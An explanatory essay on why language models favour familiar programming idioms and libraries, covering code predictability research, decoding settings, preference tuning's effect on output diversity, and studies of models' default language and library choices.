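# Why language models favour familiar code, and whether this entrenches existing programming practice

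## Why is human-written code so predictable?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a large body of existing writing, until it predicts well what comes next. It can then produce new text piece by piece. Models that write software learn largely from code that people have published. That code follows strong habits, and much of it is years old.

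Take a loop that repeats something n times. In Go, a programming language developed at Google, programmers wrote it for more than a decade like this:

`for i := 0; i < n; i++`

Since early 2024 Go has also accepted a shorter form:

`for i := range n`

Both lines count i up from 0 and stop before n. Each is an idiom, a customary way of writing a common operation in a given language, though the shorter one has had much less time to become customary. A model trained mostly on code from before 2024 will have had a great many examples of the older form and almost none of the newer one.

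One claim is that language models favour familiar code even when a newer form is available, as Go's maintainers say they have seen. A second is that this entrenches the familiar form, because it fills the code that programmers read and later models learn from, so newer forms never become common. Experiments can test the first claim fairly directly, but the evidence for the second is bound to be less direct because it concerns what a whole industry does over years. Both claims start from the fact that programmers were already writing very repetitive code before these models existed, so it matters why they did.

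### Predictability in bits

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the token was half as probable.

Suppose a model gives three outcomes after `for i :=`, with probability 0.8 for `0`, which begins the older loop, 0.1 for `range`, and 0.1 for everything else combined. Then `0` has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and `range` has 3.32 bits. The difference is 3 bits because `0` is 2³, or 8, times more probable. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.92 bits, and it would be 1.58 bits if the three outcomes were equally likely. In practice, researchers average the surprisal of real text that the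 model did not see in training. This average is strictly called cross-entropy, but many papers call it entropy.

In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) applied this measure to code, starting a line of research that has produced hundreds of papers. They used n-gram models. A 4-gram model, for example, predicts the next token from how often each possible token followed the previous three in the corpus. For each of ten Java projects, they trained models on nine tenths of the lines, tested them on the remaining tenth, and rotated the split. They did the same with two standard collections of English. English started at about 10 bits per token for a model with no context and fell to just under 8 with the longest contexts. Java fell much lower, in some cases below 2 bits, and nearly all of the improvement came from the last two or three tokens.

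The gap in predictability between Java and English is usually put at 3 to 4 bits per token, which Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Do Programmers Prefer Predictable Expressions in Code?*, translate into Java being 8 to 16 times more predictable. For example, 8 bits correspond to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, 5 bits to a choice among 32, and 4 bits to a choice among 16. The ratio is a per-token average, and many Java tokens are brackets and semicolons that anyone could guess, so it does not mean that a Java program is eight times simpler than an essay.

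Much of the regularity is specific to particular projects. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on the other nine, the surprisal was always higher than within the project. Programs of the same kind also share some regularity. Among programs for the Ubuntu operating system, surprisal was 3 to 4.5 bits per token between those written for the same purpose, and 5 to 5.5 bits between those written for different purposes. How familiar an expression is therefore depends on the project and the kind of program it appears in.

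### How much of it is grammar?

Java code may be predictable because the language's grammar forbids most sequences of tokens, leaving programmers little choice. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tried to separate the effect of grammar from that of programmers' choices. They first checked whether the gap was peculiar to Java, and found that Haskell, Ruby, Clojure and C were also more predictable than English, German and Spanish. Programming languages also differ from one another in predictability, and these differences persist in modern models. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranked languages by predictability for 18 language models, and Shell, used for command-line scripts, was the least predictable for all of them.

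Next they removed keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and articles, pronouns, conjunctions and other grammatical words from the English. This left mostly names and values in the code, and nouns, verbs and adjectives in the English. If grammar alone explained the gap in predictability, the gap should have narrowed, but it widened from about 3 bits to 5.5 with an n-gram model and from 4.3 bits to 6.6 with a small neural network.

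A further test, however, showed that grammar explains much of the difference between Java and English. The researchers gave their models the full grammatical structure of each Java file and English sentence, leaving only the word in each slot to predict. With their larger neural network, the gap between the two languages then shrank from about 3.4 bits to 0.9, which would mean that grammar accounts for roughly three quarters of it. That probably overstates grammar's share, because a program's structure also reflects its author's choices, such as whether to use a loop or a function call. The remaining 0.9 bits make the typical Java token nearly twice as predictable as an English one when the structure of both is known.

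Rahman and colleagues argued that code loses much of its extra repetitiveness when its grammatical tokens are removed. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues reply that this work compared code both with and without those tokens to English that always had its grammar words removed. Removing them from both code and English gives the wider gap reported above.

If part of the repetition is choice, one suggested reason is that people fall back on fixed phrases when writing is hard or when a misreading would have serious consequences. Casalnuovo and colleagues looked for the same effect in English and found that essays by language learners, United States law, NASA directives and cooking recipes were all more predictable than general English, though less predictable than Java. With the neural model, law and recipes came within little more than one bit of Java.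 This fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because recipes also keep to a narrow range of subjects, which could itself make them predictable.

### Two forms with one meaning

In code, unlike ordinary language, a researcher can change the form while keeping the meaning fixed, and see which form people use. For example, `i = 1 + i` does exactly what `i = i + 1` does, whereas "butter and bread" differs slightly in meaning from "bread and butter". Casalnuovo and colleagues used this approach on a large scale in their 2020 study. They took 30 popular Java projects and 30 popular Python projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, trained models on about 70 per cent of the projects, and used expressions from the rest. A program then rewrote those expressions without changing their result. It swapped the two sides of an addition or multiplication, reversed comparisons (`a <= b` into `b >= a`),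 and added or removed parentheses that did not affect the order of operations.

The models generally gave the programmer's original code a higher probability than the rewritten version. For 20,829 swaps of arithmetic in Java, the difference was about 0.75 bits, which makes the original 1.7 times as probable. With a model that also tracked patterns within the file, the difference was about 3 bits, or a factor of 8. For reversed comparisons, the difference was 1.2 bits in Java and 1.7 in Python. Removing unneeded parentheses made no measurable difference with the basic model, apparently because programmers do not agree on when to use them. Style guides rarely cover these choices, so explicit rules cannot explain the pattern.

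The same researchers then surveyed people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had passed a short test of reading Java. Each question showed two equivalent lines, such as `new byte[10 + length]` and `new byte[length + 10]`, and asked which the participant would rather write or would find easier to read. The first survey had 60 participants and used pairs that an n-gram model scored very differently. The second had 59 and used pairs scored by a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The two scores in a pair ranged from nearly equal to far apart.

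| Rewrite | Extra surprisal of the rewritten form, basic n-gram model (Java) | Pairs where most people chose the more predictable line, first survey | The same, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap sides of + or * | 0.75 bits | 65% | 75% |
| Turn a comparison round | 1.2 bits | 80% | 81% |
| Add parentheses | 0.33 bits | 50% | 78% |
| Remove parentheses | none measurable | 68% | 66% |

Across all individual answers, participants chose the more predictable line 62 per cent of the time in the first survey and 67 per cent in the second, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing in either survey. In the second survey, each extra bit of difference in predictability raised the odds of choosing the original line by about 11 per cent, so a ten-bit difference nearly tripled them. The preference was real but mild, and the better model matched it more closely. In the first survey, participants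 tended to prefer more parentheses whatever the n-gram model predicted.

We can infer less about old and new idioms from these results than it might seem, because the rewrites were tiny and neither form in a pair had any technical advantage. The surveys also could not separate ease of writing from ease of reading, or show where the preference comes from. In ordinary language, such preferences come partly from general rules and partly from repeated exposure to a phrase, and Casalnuovo and colleagues leave open how the two combine in code. If the preference comes mostly from exposure, then programmers like the common form because it is common, and they could come to prefer a newer form once they had seen enough of it.

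Predictable code seems to be slightly easier to understand. In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan had people work out in their heads what a line of Java would produce. Each line came in a more predictable and a more surprising version, and the 111 participants in the analysis each saw one version from each of 32 pairs. They took 21.8 seconds on average with the more predictable version and 23.3 with the more surprising one. They were also more accurate with the predictable version, but that difference could have been due to chance.

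Individual lines varied far more than the averages. Rewriting `hours * 60 * 60` as `60 * hours * 60` added 22.5 seconds to the median time. The model's ranking was a very poor guide to clarity in another case, where removing the redundant parentheses from `(2.0 / sampleSize) * (prediction - lb)` made the line more predictable, but the share of correct answers fell from 93 to 57 per cent.

### Surprising lines and bugs

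A preference for familiar code is harder to dismiss if familiar code is also more likely to work. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) tested whether it is in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects, treating a change as a fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix". They counted the lines a fix deleted as buggy and the lines it added as corrected. They then computed each line's average surprisal per token, using a model trained on the project's other files that also took account of patterns in the line's own file.

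Buggy lines were about 1.7 bits more surprising than other lines when the fix deleted no more than two lines, which makes their tokens roughly a third as probable. Across all fixes of up to 30 deleted lines, the difference was 0.8 bits, perhaps because large fixes include many harmless lines. Corrections lowered surprisal by about 1.6 bits for the smallest fixes and a little over half a bit for the whole set. In Netty, a networking framework, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times. Correcting the call lowered the line's surprisal from 5.96 bits to 1.34. In the search library Lucene, a line created a directory without checking whether this had worked. Adding the usual check lowered its surprisal from 9.21 bits to 5.34.

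Raw surprisal was a weak tool for finding bugs. When a reviewer could inspect only 5 per cent of the lines, starting with the most surprising ones scored 17 per cent better than picking lines at random. It scored more than twice as well as random only after the researchers adjusted surprisal for the type of line and how often lines of that type had contained bugs before.

Surprisal measures how far a line of code is from past practice, and a line can be far from past practice because it is wrong or because it is new. In one case, a new logging statement scored as highly surprising only because the project had contained nothing like it, although there was nothing wrong with it. A newly introduced idiom would score high for the same reason. A faulty line can also look ordinary. One programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`, and correcting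 the mistake raised the line's surprisal by 5.75 bits.

A model's preference for familiar code is partly useful because, other things equal, familiar code is somewhat less likely to contain a bug, a little quicker to read, and more often the version programmers would pick. The preference is a problem only where programming practice has changed, or should change, because familiarity is then a poor guide to which code is better.

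### What training does with these habits

Modern language models are neural networks and do not keep tables of counts as n-gram models do, but the first and longest stage of their training has the same goal. The network reads a passage from the corpus, assigns probabilities to the next token, and receives a penalty equal to the surprisal of the token that actually came next. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. Repeating this over trillions of tokens lowers the average surprisal.

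What that rewards is easiest to see with the two loops. Suppose that in some context 90 of every 100 loops in the corpus take the older form and 10 the newer. A model that gives each form a probability of 0.5 pays 1 bit on average. A model that gives the older form 0.9 pays 0.47 bits. One that goes further and gives it 0.99 pays 0.68, because the newer form still turns up one time in ten and now costs 6.6 bits whenever it does. In general, if a share q of the cases take the older form and the model gives it probability p, the average penalty is

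−q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

and this is smallest when p equals q. The best a model can do is to match the frequencies in its corpus.

The penalty does not depend on which loop is better, so a form with a ten-year head start keeps its lead in the model only because of that head start. A form introduced after the training cut-off, the date of the newest material in the corpus, has no frequency for the model to match. But the penalty also increases if the model exaggerates the older form's lead. A model that matched its corpus exactly, and wrote by drawing tokens at its own probabilities, would still produce the newer loop one time in ten, so training of this kind passes on the existing mixture of old and new forms.

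The frequencies that a model matches also depend on context. The studies of individual projects found that code has strong local patterns, and a network trained on code learns to use them. If a file already contains the newer loop form `for i := range n`, the model becomes much more likely to produce it, so the same model can favour the newer form in one project and the older form in the next. Exact contexts seldom repeat, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. Its probabilities therefore match the real frequencies only approximately, and it has the least to learn from when a form is rare.

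Developers then train the model further, usually on examples of instructions carried out well, followed by preference tuning, which rewards the kind of answer that human raters like. For programming they add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model attempts a problem and earns a reward if its attempt passes an automatic check such as a test suite. The goal is now to pass the check, so a program that resembles nothing in the corpus can earn full reward. But where the old and new idioms behave identically, both pass the same tests, so this reward does not shift the model from one to the other.

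Code written by language models appears to be less varied than human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human-written programs with the output of three language models in Python, Java and C, again using n-gram models to measure predictability. With variable and function names masked, the human code was less predictable than every model's code in all three languages. Models that merely reproduced the mixture in their corpus should write code about as varied as human code, so something between the corpus and the finished program, such as preference tuning or the temperature setting used when the model writes, must be narrowing the range.

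## Does a model simply write the most likely code?

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate procedure, called decoding, selects one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so an idiom with a probability of 0.3 turns up in about three cases out of ten. A common explanation for the familiar look of model-written code is that a model always emits the most probable token, but this is false for most models in use today.

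Decoding and preference tuning can each narrow the range of code a model writes, and the same arithmetic explains part of both effects.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how closely sampling follows the model's own probabilities. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the decoding procedure draws that token with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

The top line raises the token's probability to the power 1/T, and the bottom line rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same. Software usually divides the network's raw scores by T instead, which has the same effect.

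Suppose an older idiom has probability 0.7 and a newer one 0.3. At temperature 0.5 each probability is squared, giving 0.49 and 0.09, so the older idiom's share rises to 0.49/0.58, or 84 per cent. At 0.2 each is raised to the fifth power, and the share is almost 99 per cent. As T approaches 0 the procedure approaches greedy decoding, in which the model never writes the newer idiom. Temperatures above 1 lower the older idiom's share, which would be 60 per cent at a temperature of 2.

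Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them is called sharpening. Its effect on a whole program is much larger than on a single choice. Take a program with ten such choices, each with the same odds and independent of the others:

| Decoding | Older idiom at a single choice | Older idiom at all ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 2.8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.5% | 19% |
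| Temperature 0.2 | 98.6% | 87% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, the program that uses only older idioms is still the most likely of the 1,024 possible programs. Any particular program with one newer idiom and nine older ones has a probability of only 1.2 per cent. But the 1,023 programs with at least one newer idiom together account for over 97 per cent of samples, and the average sample contains three newer idioms. At temperature 0.2, the same model writes the program with only older idioms nearly nine times out of ten.

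### The likeliest token and the likeliest program

Even greedy decoding does not reliably produce the most probable program. Suppose a model is writing a Go function that reports whether a list contains a certain value. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to `for`, which begins a hand-written loop, and 0.4 to `return`, which begins a one-line call to the newer library function `slices.Contains`. The loop can be written in two equally likely ways, so each complete loop version has a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding picks `for` and produces one of the loops, although the library call is the most probable program at 0.4.

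The effect of sharpening also depends on whether it acts on tokens or on complete programs. Temperature acts on one token at a time, and at 0.5 it cuts the library call's share from 40 to 31 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of the three complete programs and rescaling them would raise that share to 47 per cent. An older approach with many variants can have the highest total probability at the first token even when the most likely complete program uses a newer approach with only one variant.

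Researchers once assumed that the best text was the most probable one, and that the difficulty was finding it. There are too many possible texts to check them all, so they used beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends each by one token. Greedy decoding is beam search that keeps only one. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) describes how Stahlberg and Byrne ran an exact search for the most probable output in machine translation, and it returned an empty string more than half the time.

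This can happen because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 20-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 1.2 per cent, so a model that gives a 2 per cent chance to stopping at once will rank the empty answer higher. An exact search accepts a very surprising token, such as one that ends the text immediately, if that avoids enough surprisal later. Beam search with a small beam discards such a token before the longer alternatives have accumulated more surprisal. Meister and colleagues argue that beam search worked because this limitation makes it spread surprisal evenly over a sentence, as human speakers tend to do. When they added a penalty for surprising steps to an exact search, it produced translations about as good as those from beam search.

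Beam search also failed in freer writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue passages from the web. When it continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes using beam search, the model soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Human text was much less regular, with surprising tokens among the predictable ones. Sampling from the full list of probabilities produced incoherent text instead. The researchers attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often enough to derail a passage.

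Their remedy was nucleus sampling, which many systems call top-p. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and samples from what remains. This works well against nonsense, but it does not distinguish nonsense from a rare idiom. If an older idiom has a probability of 0.96 and a newer one 0.04, then with p set to 0.95 the set contains only the older idiom, and the newer one never appears, even at temperature 1.

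### What current models use

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) lists default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 for the open models it tested and 1.0 for the closed ones. It also notes that the models with lower temperatures used less varied libraries. In the example above, a temperature of 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the older idiom's share from 70 per cent to between 77 and 80.

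More recent models mostly use a temperature of 1 or don't let the user choose. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on hard reasoning tasks. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that rejects any value except 1. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both temperature and top-p. The developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite do the same. According to Kimi's documentation, users cannot change the temperature of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its top-p stays at 0.95. Some models still seem to let users set the temperature, since Anthropic's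 *Release notes* (2026) mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with non-default values.

If a model ignores the temperature setting, its developer may apply a different value internally, so users cannot be sure that it samples at 1. But where the published default is 1, low temperature cannot explain why the code is uniform. The uniformity must already be in the model's probabilities or come from a cutoff such as top-p.

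Raising the temperature has little effect when one option is far more likely than the others. An option with a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1 still has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1.5. Twist and colleagues asked two models to start five software projects at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, without naming a programming language. For a low-latency trading platform, where Python is a poor fit, both models used Python in essentially every answer at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1.5, one model still did, while GPT-4o-mini used Python in 65 per cent of its answers and a different language in only 1 per cent. Most of the rest probably contained no code that the researchers' program could recognise.

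### How preference tuning changes the odds

Preference tuning starts with comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version, developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that wins. They adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the model it started as, usually called the base or reference model. It is the average of ln(tuned probability / base probability) over the tuned model's answers. The penalty weight β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of KL divergence.

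The best possible result has a simple form. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. For that to hold, reward − β log(tuned probability / base probability) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the derivation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns the formula round to train a model on the raters' choices directly, with no separate reward model, and developers often use that method, DPO, in place of the original one.

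If the two idioms receive the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so they stay at 0.7 and 0.3. If the newer one receives 1 unit more and β is 0.5, its probability relative to the older one grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which raises it from 0.3 to 0.76. So preference tuning has no built-in bias towards the common form, and raters who valued modern code could make the newer idiom the more likely one.

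A small β does make the outcome very sensitive to small differences in reward. If the older idiom has a reward advantage of 0.1, its share rises from 70 to 86 per cent when β is 0.1, and to 99.7 per cent when β is 0.02. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that variety is lost because maximising average reward pushes the model to settle on one outcome, and the penalty only resists that pressure. On this account, any slight but consistent preference is enough, even if raters do not favour typical text in general.

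### Do raters favour typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate the cause in the raters. They call it typicality bias, a tendency to choose the more conventional of two answers even when it is no better, and they point to psychological research in which people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to process. In their model, the reward has two parts:

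reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability)

with α measuring the strength of the bias. In the tuning formula, exp(α log p / β) is the same as p^(α/β), which gives

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

When two answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels and only the power changes their relative probability. A positive α therefore sharpens the distribution, as a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β) would if it acted on whole answers. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the older idiom rises from 70 to 84 per cent, even though the user's temperature setting is still 1.

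*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the answer that a base model gave a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The paper estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In a looser test on four preference collections, base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That test did not hold correctness equal, and GPT-4 was the rater in one of the collections.

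This is good evidence that raters lean towards typical answers, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The typical answer may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to pick it. The tests also did not examine code separately. The closest evidence for code comes from Casalnuovo and colleagues' surveys, in which people mildly preferred the more predictable of two equivalent lines of Java.

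The formula also makes the amount of sharpening implied by the estimate look more certain than it is. It applies α to the log probability of a whole answer, while the 0.57 comes from the average log probability per token, which hardly changes when one idiom is swapped in a 100-token answer. If β is 0.1, putting an α of 0.57 straight into the formula gives a power of 6.7 and raises the older idiom from 70 per cent to 99.7. Applying the same α to the per-token average, as in the researchers' measurement, raises it only to 71. A bias of this size could therefore matter a great deal when whole answers differ in style throughout, but very little when they differ in a single loop.

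### Where the variety goes

Tuned models write less varied text than the base models they come from, but preference tuning is not always the main reason. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every intermediate stage. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, three of them involving code. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using another network that represents each text as a list of numbers. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

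| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference tuning (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before preference tuning, while learning to imitate 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and recovered part of the loss by training on answers from a wider range of sources, but DPO then removed much of the gain. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with automatic checks, and kept nearly all its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the method. Typicality bias in human raters cannot account for the 62 per cent, because no raters were involved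 in the imitation stage.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found the opposite order, in which imitating examples preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test set drew answers that all had the same meaning. The two results are compatible if Liu's examples were broad, since the Olmo comparison suggests that narrow examples remove most of the diversity before DPO begins.

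Some of the variety lost in code was only variety in mistakes. Programs can be wrong in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes looks less diverse. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38 per cent of the drop in diversity to less variety among correct programs and the rest to the loss of wrong ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, less variety among correct answers accounted for 83 per cent of the drop.

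*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that tuned models produce more distinct valid outputs than base models, on programming tasks among others. However, a larger share of the tuned models' valid outputs are repeats. For example, if 100 attempts by a base model yield 20 working programs, 15 of them distinct, and 100 attempts by a tuned model yield 80 working programs, 30 of them distinct, the tuned model has produced twice as many different solutions. But a programmer who asks it once is more likely to get one of the usual solutions. The spread of idioms depends mostly on what people get when they ask once.

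All these measures compare what programs mean or do, so they would barely distinguish two loops that differ only in idiom. They show that tuning can considerably narrow the range of a model's output, but it is still unclear how much this narrowing affects the choice between an old idiom and a new one.

The less common options remain in the model, at least in part. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that tuned models can state how often each answer should occur, yet return nearly the same answer each time they are asked for just one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites related work in which this failure grew at every stage of tuning. The prompting method in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the model's ability to describe the distribution by asking for several answers, say five, with their probabilities. In creative writing, this gave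 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request.

Much of that gain seems to come from asking for several answers. For jokes, the diversity score was 30 with an ordinary request, 59 with a request for a list, and 62.5 with a request for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93 per cent of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87 per cent. A programmer who wants to see alternatives can probably just ask for a few.

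### The same idiom in a different file

So far the older idiom has had a fixed probability of 0.7, but, as with the two Go loops, its actual probability depends on what the file already contains. In a file full of new idioms, the new idiom is the most likely, so even greedy decoding will write it.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 30 of every 100 files in the corpus are in a newer style and use the newer idiom 95 per cent of the time, while the other 70 use it 5 per cent of the time. With no other information, the best estimate for the newer idiom is 32 per cent. If the file already contains one example of it, the file is probably one of the 30, and the estimate for the next case rises to 85 per cent. After two examples it is 94 per cent, and sharpening then favours the newer idiom.

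This consistency changes the earlier result for ten choices, which assumed that each choice was independent. With files like these, a model's first few choices would largely determine the rest. At temperature 1, and with no existing code to follow, it would write the older idiom at all ten places 42 per cent of the time, rather than 2.8 per cent, and the newer idiom at all ten places 18 per cent of the time.

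Real models are strongly sensitive to what they have just read or written. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, each repetition made GPT-2 give a higher probability to the next, which is partly why its text got stuck in loops. Twist and colleagues had models list the best languages for a project and then use the list in choosing one. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini went from Python in every answer to C++ in every answer. The instruction to use the list must account for some of the change, but C++ was in the context only because the model had listed it.

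A programmer can therefore make the preferred style more likely by supplying a few lines written in it. The older form has its greatest advantage when the file is empty and the request is short, because the output then depends mostly on how often each form appears in the training corpus, along with any effects of tuning and decoding.

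## What do models choose when the prompt leaves the choice open?

A request such as "write a web server" does not name a programming language or a library (ready-made code that a program imports), so the model has to choose both. Researchers can send many such requests and count which languages and libraries the model chooses. This shows the model's defaults more directly than its probabilities do.

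*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, reports an early count. The researchers gave Codex the comment `# import machine learning package`, followed by the word `import`, and collected 100 continuations. Six suggested TensorFlow and three suggested PyTorch, two libraries that do roughly the same job. Nine suggestions are too few to show a preference, since two equally likely libraries would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

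The paper's appendix on economic effects predicted that programmers would start asking the model for the best package instead of searching the web, and would accept its suggestion partly because they assumed the model would be most helpful with that package. Leading packages might then become more entrenched. The model would have no information about packages released after its training, and it might suggest deprecated methods, which a library's maintainers advise people to stop using. The appendix also gave reasons why the effect might be small. Programmers mostly import packages they already know, and a popular package has real advantages, because other people can run and understand the code. The appendix called for comparing the packages in a model's output with those in its training data. Outsiders still cannot do this for most commercial models, because developers rarely disclose their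 training data.

### Libraries in the models of 2023 and 2024

Twist and colleagues tested eight models: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and one each from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. To see which libraries the models chose, they used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks with reference solutions. They kept 525 tasks whose descriptions did not reveal a library used in the solution, and had each model answer each one three times.

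Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks, about as many as the 34 used across the reference solutions to the same tasks. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of narrowness, although Twist and colleagues see a lack of diversity in the models' choices, and Python has over 7,000 libraries with more than 100,000 downloads each.

Their figures for NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, are stronger evidence. The reference solutions did not use NumPy in 305 tasks, but at least one model imported it in 192 of those. Individual models imported it in 76 to 165 of them. Often the task needed only a simple calculation.

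The main prompt told models to "choose, import and use at least one external library", which could have inflated these numbers. Twist and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models, first making the external library optional and then removing the instruction. The same few libraries still dominated, some at higher rates than before. The use of external libraries fell clearly only when the prompt told the models to keep to Python's standard library unless strictly necessary. The wording affected how often models imported a library but had little effect on which ones they picked.

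Twist and colleagues also compared widely used libraries with rivals that were gaining popularity faster, as measured by GitHub stars, which users add to projects as bookmarks.

| Purpose | Most used | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas (2010), 58% of tasks | Polars (2020), no tasks |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011), 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013), one task |
| Web servers | Flask (2010), 88% of answers | FastAPI (2018), 9% of answers |
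| Spreading work over many computers | Dask (2015), 52% of answers | Ray (2016), 16%; Celery (2009), 0.4% |

Age alone does not explain the choices in the table, because the models used Celery least even though it is the oldest of the three libraries in its row. Stars roughly indicate how many people use a library, but they are a poor measure of how well it suits a task.

The averages hide differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48 per cent of its web servers and Flask in 39 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku used FastAPI in 23 per cent, GPT-4o-mini in 2 per cent, and the other five models never used it. The two Claude models also had the latest training cut-off of the eight, July 2024. Models also differed in machine learning, where GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow in 97 per cent of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch in all of its answers. Eight models are too few to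 separate the effect of the cut-off from those of size and developer, but even in 2024 not every model defaulted to the older library.

### Python by default

To test which programming languages models choose, Twist and colleagues took tasks from six collections and removed any that named a language. Each model wrote at least one Python solution for 90 to 97 per cent of the tasks. The exception was a collection built from comments in Java programs, for which both Claude models used Java more often than Python. Those tasks didn't name Java, so the models were presumably responding to how Java programmers describe their code.

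Python is a sensible default for short exercises, so the researchers also asked for the initial code of five projects where they considered it a poor choice: a web server for many simultaneous requests, a graphical application for several operating systems, a low-latency trading platform, a library for parallel processing and a system-level command-line tool. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58 per cent), and JavaScript in 8. None of the 4,000 answers used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

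Starting in Python can make sense, since a team may want a quick prototype before it writes the fast version. But when the researchers asked for a ranked list of the best languages for each project, no model put Python first for any of them, and 6 of the 40 lists began with Rust. Only 7 of the lists began with the language the model used most for that project. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini ranked Go first and Python eighth, but it used JavaScript in 73 per cent of its answers, Python in 28 per cent and Go in 2 per cent.

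Twist and colleagues also report low consistency between the libraries models recommend and the ones they use, but this is partly because their measure compares whole rankings. All eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first for a database project and used it in at least 99 per cent of their answers, yet the measure showed no significant agreement. For web servers, seven of the eight models used their first recommendation most often. The evidence for a gap between advice and practice is therefore mainly about languages.

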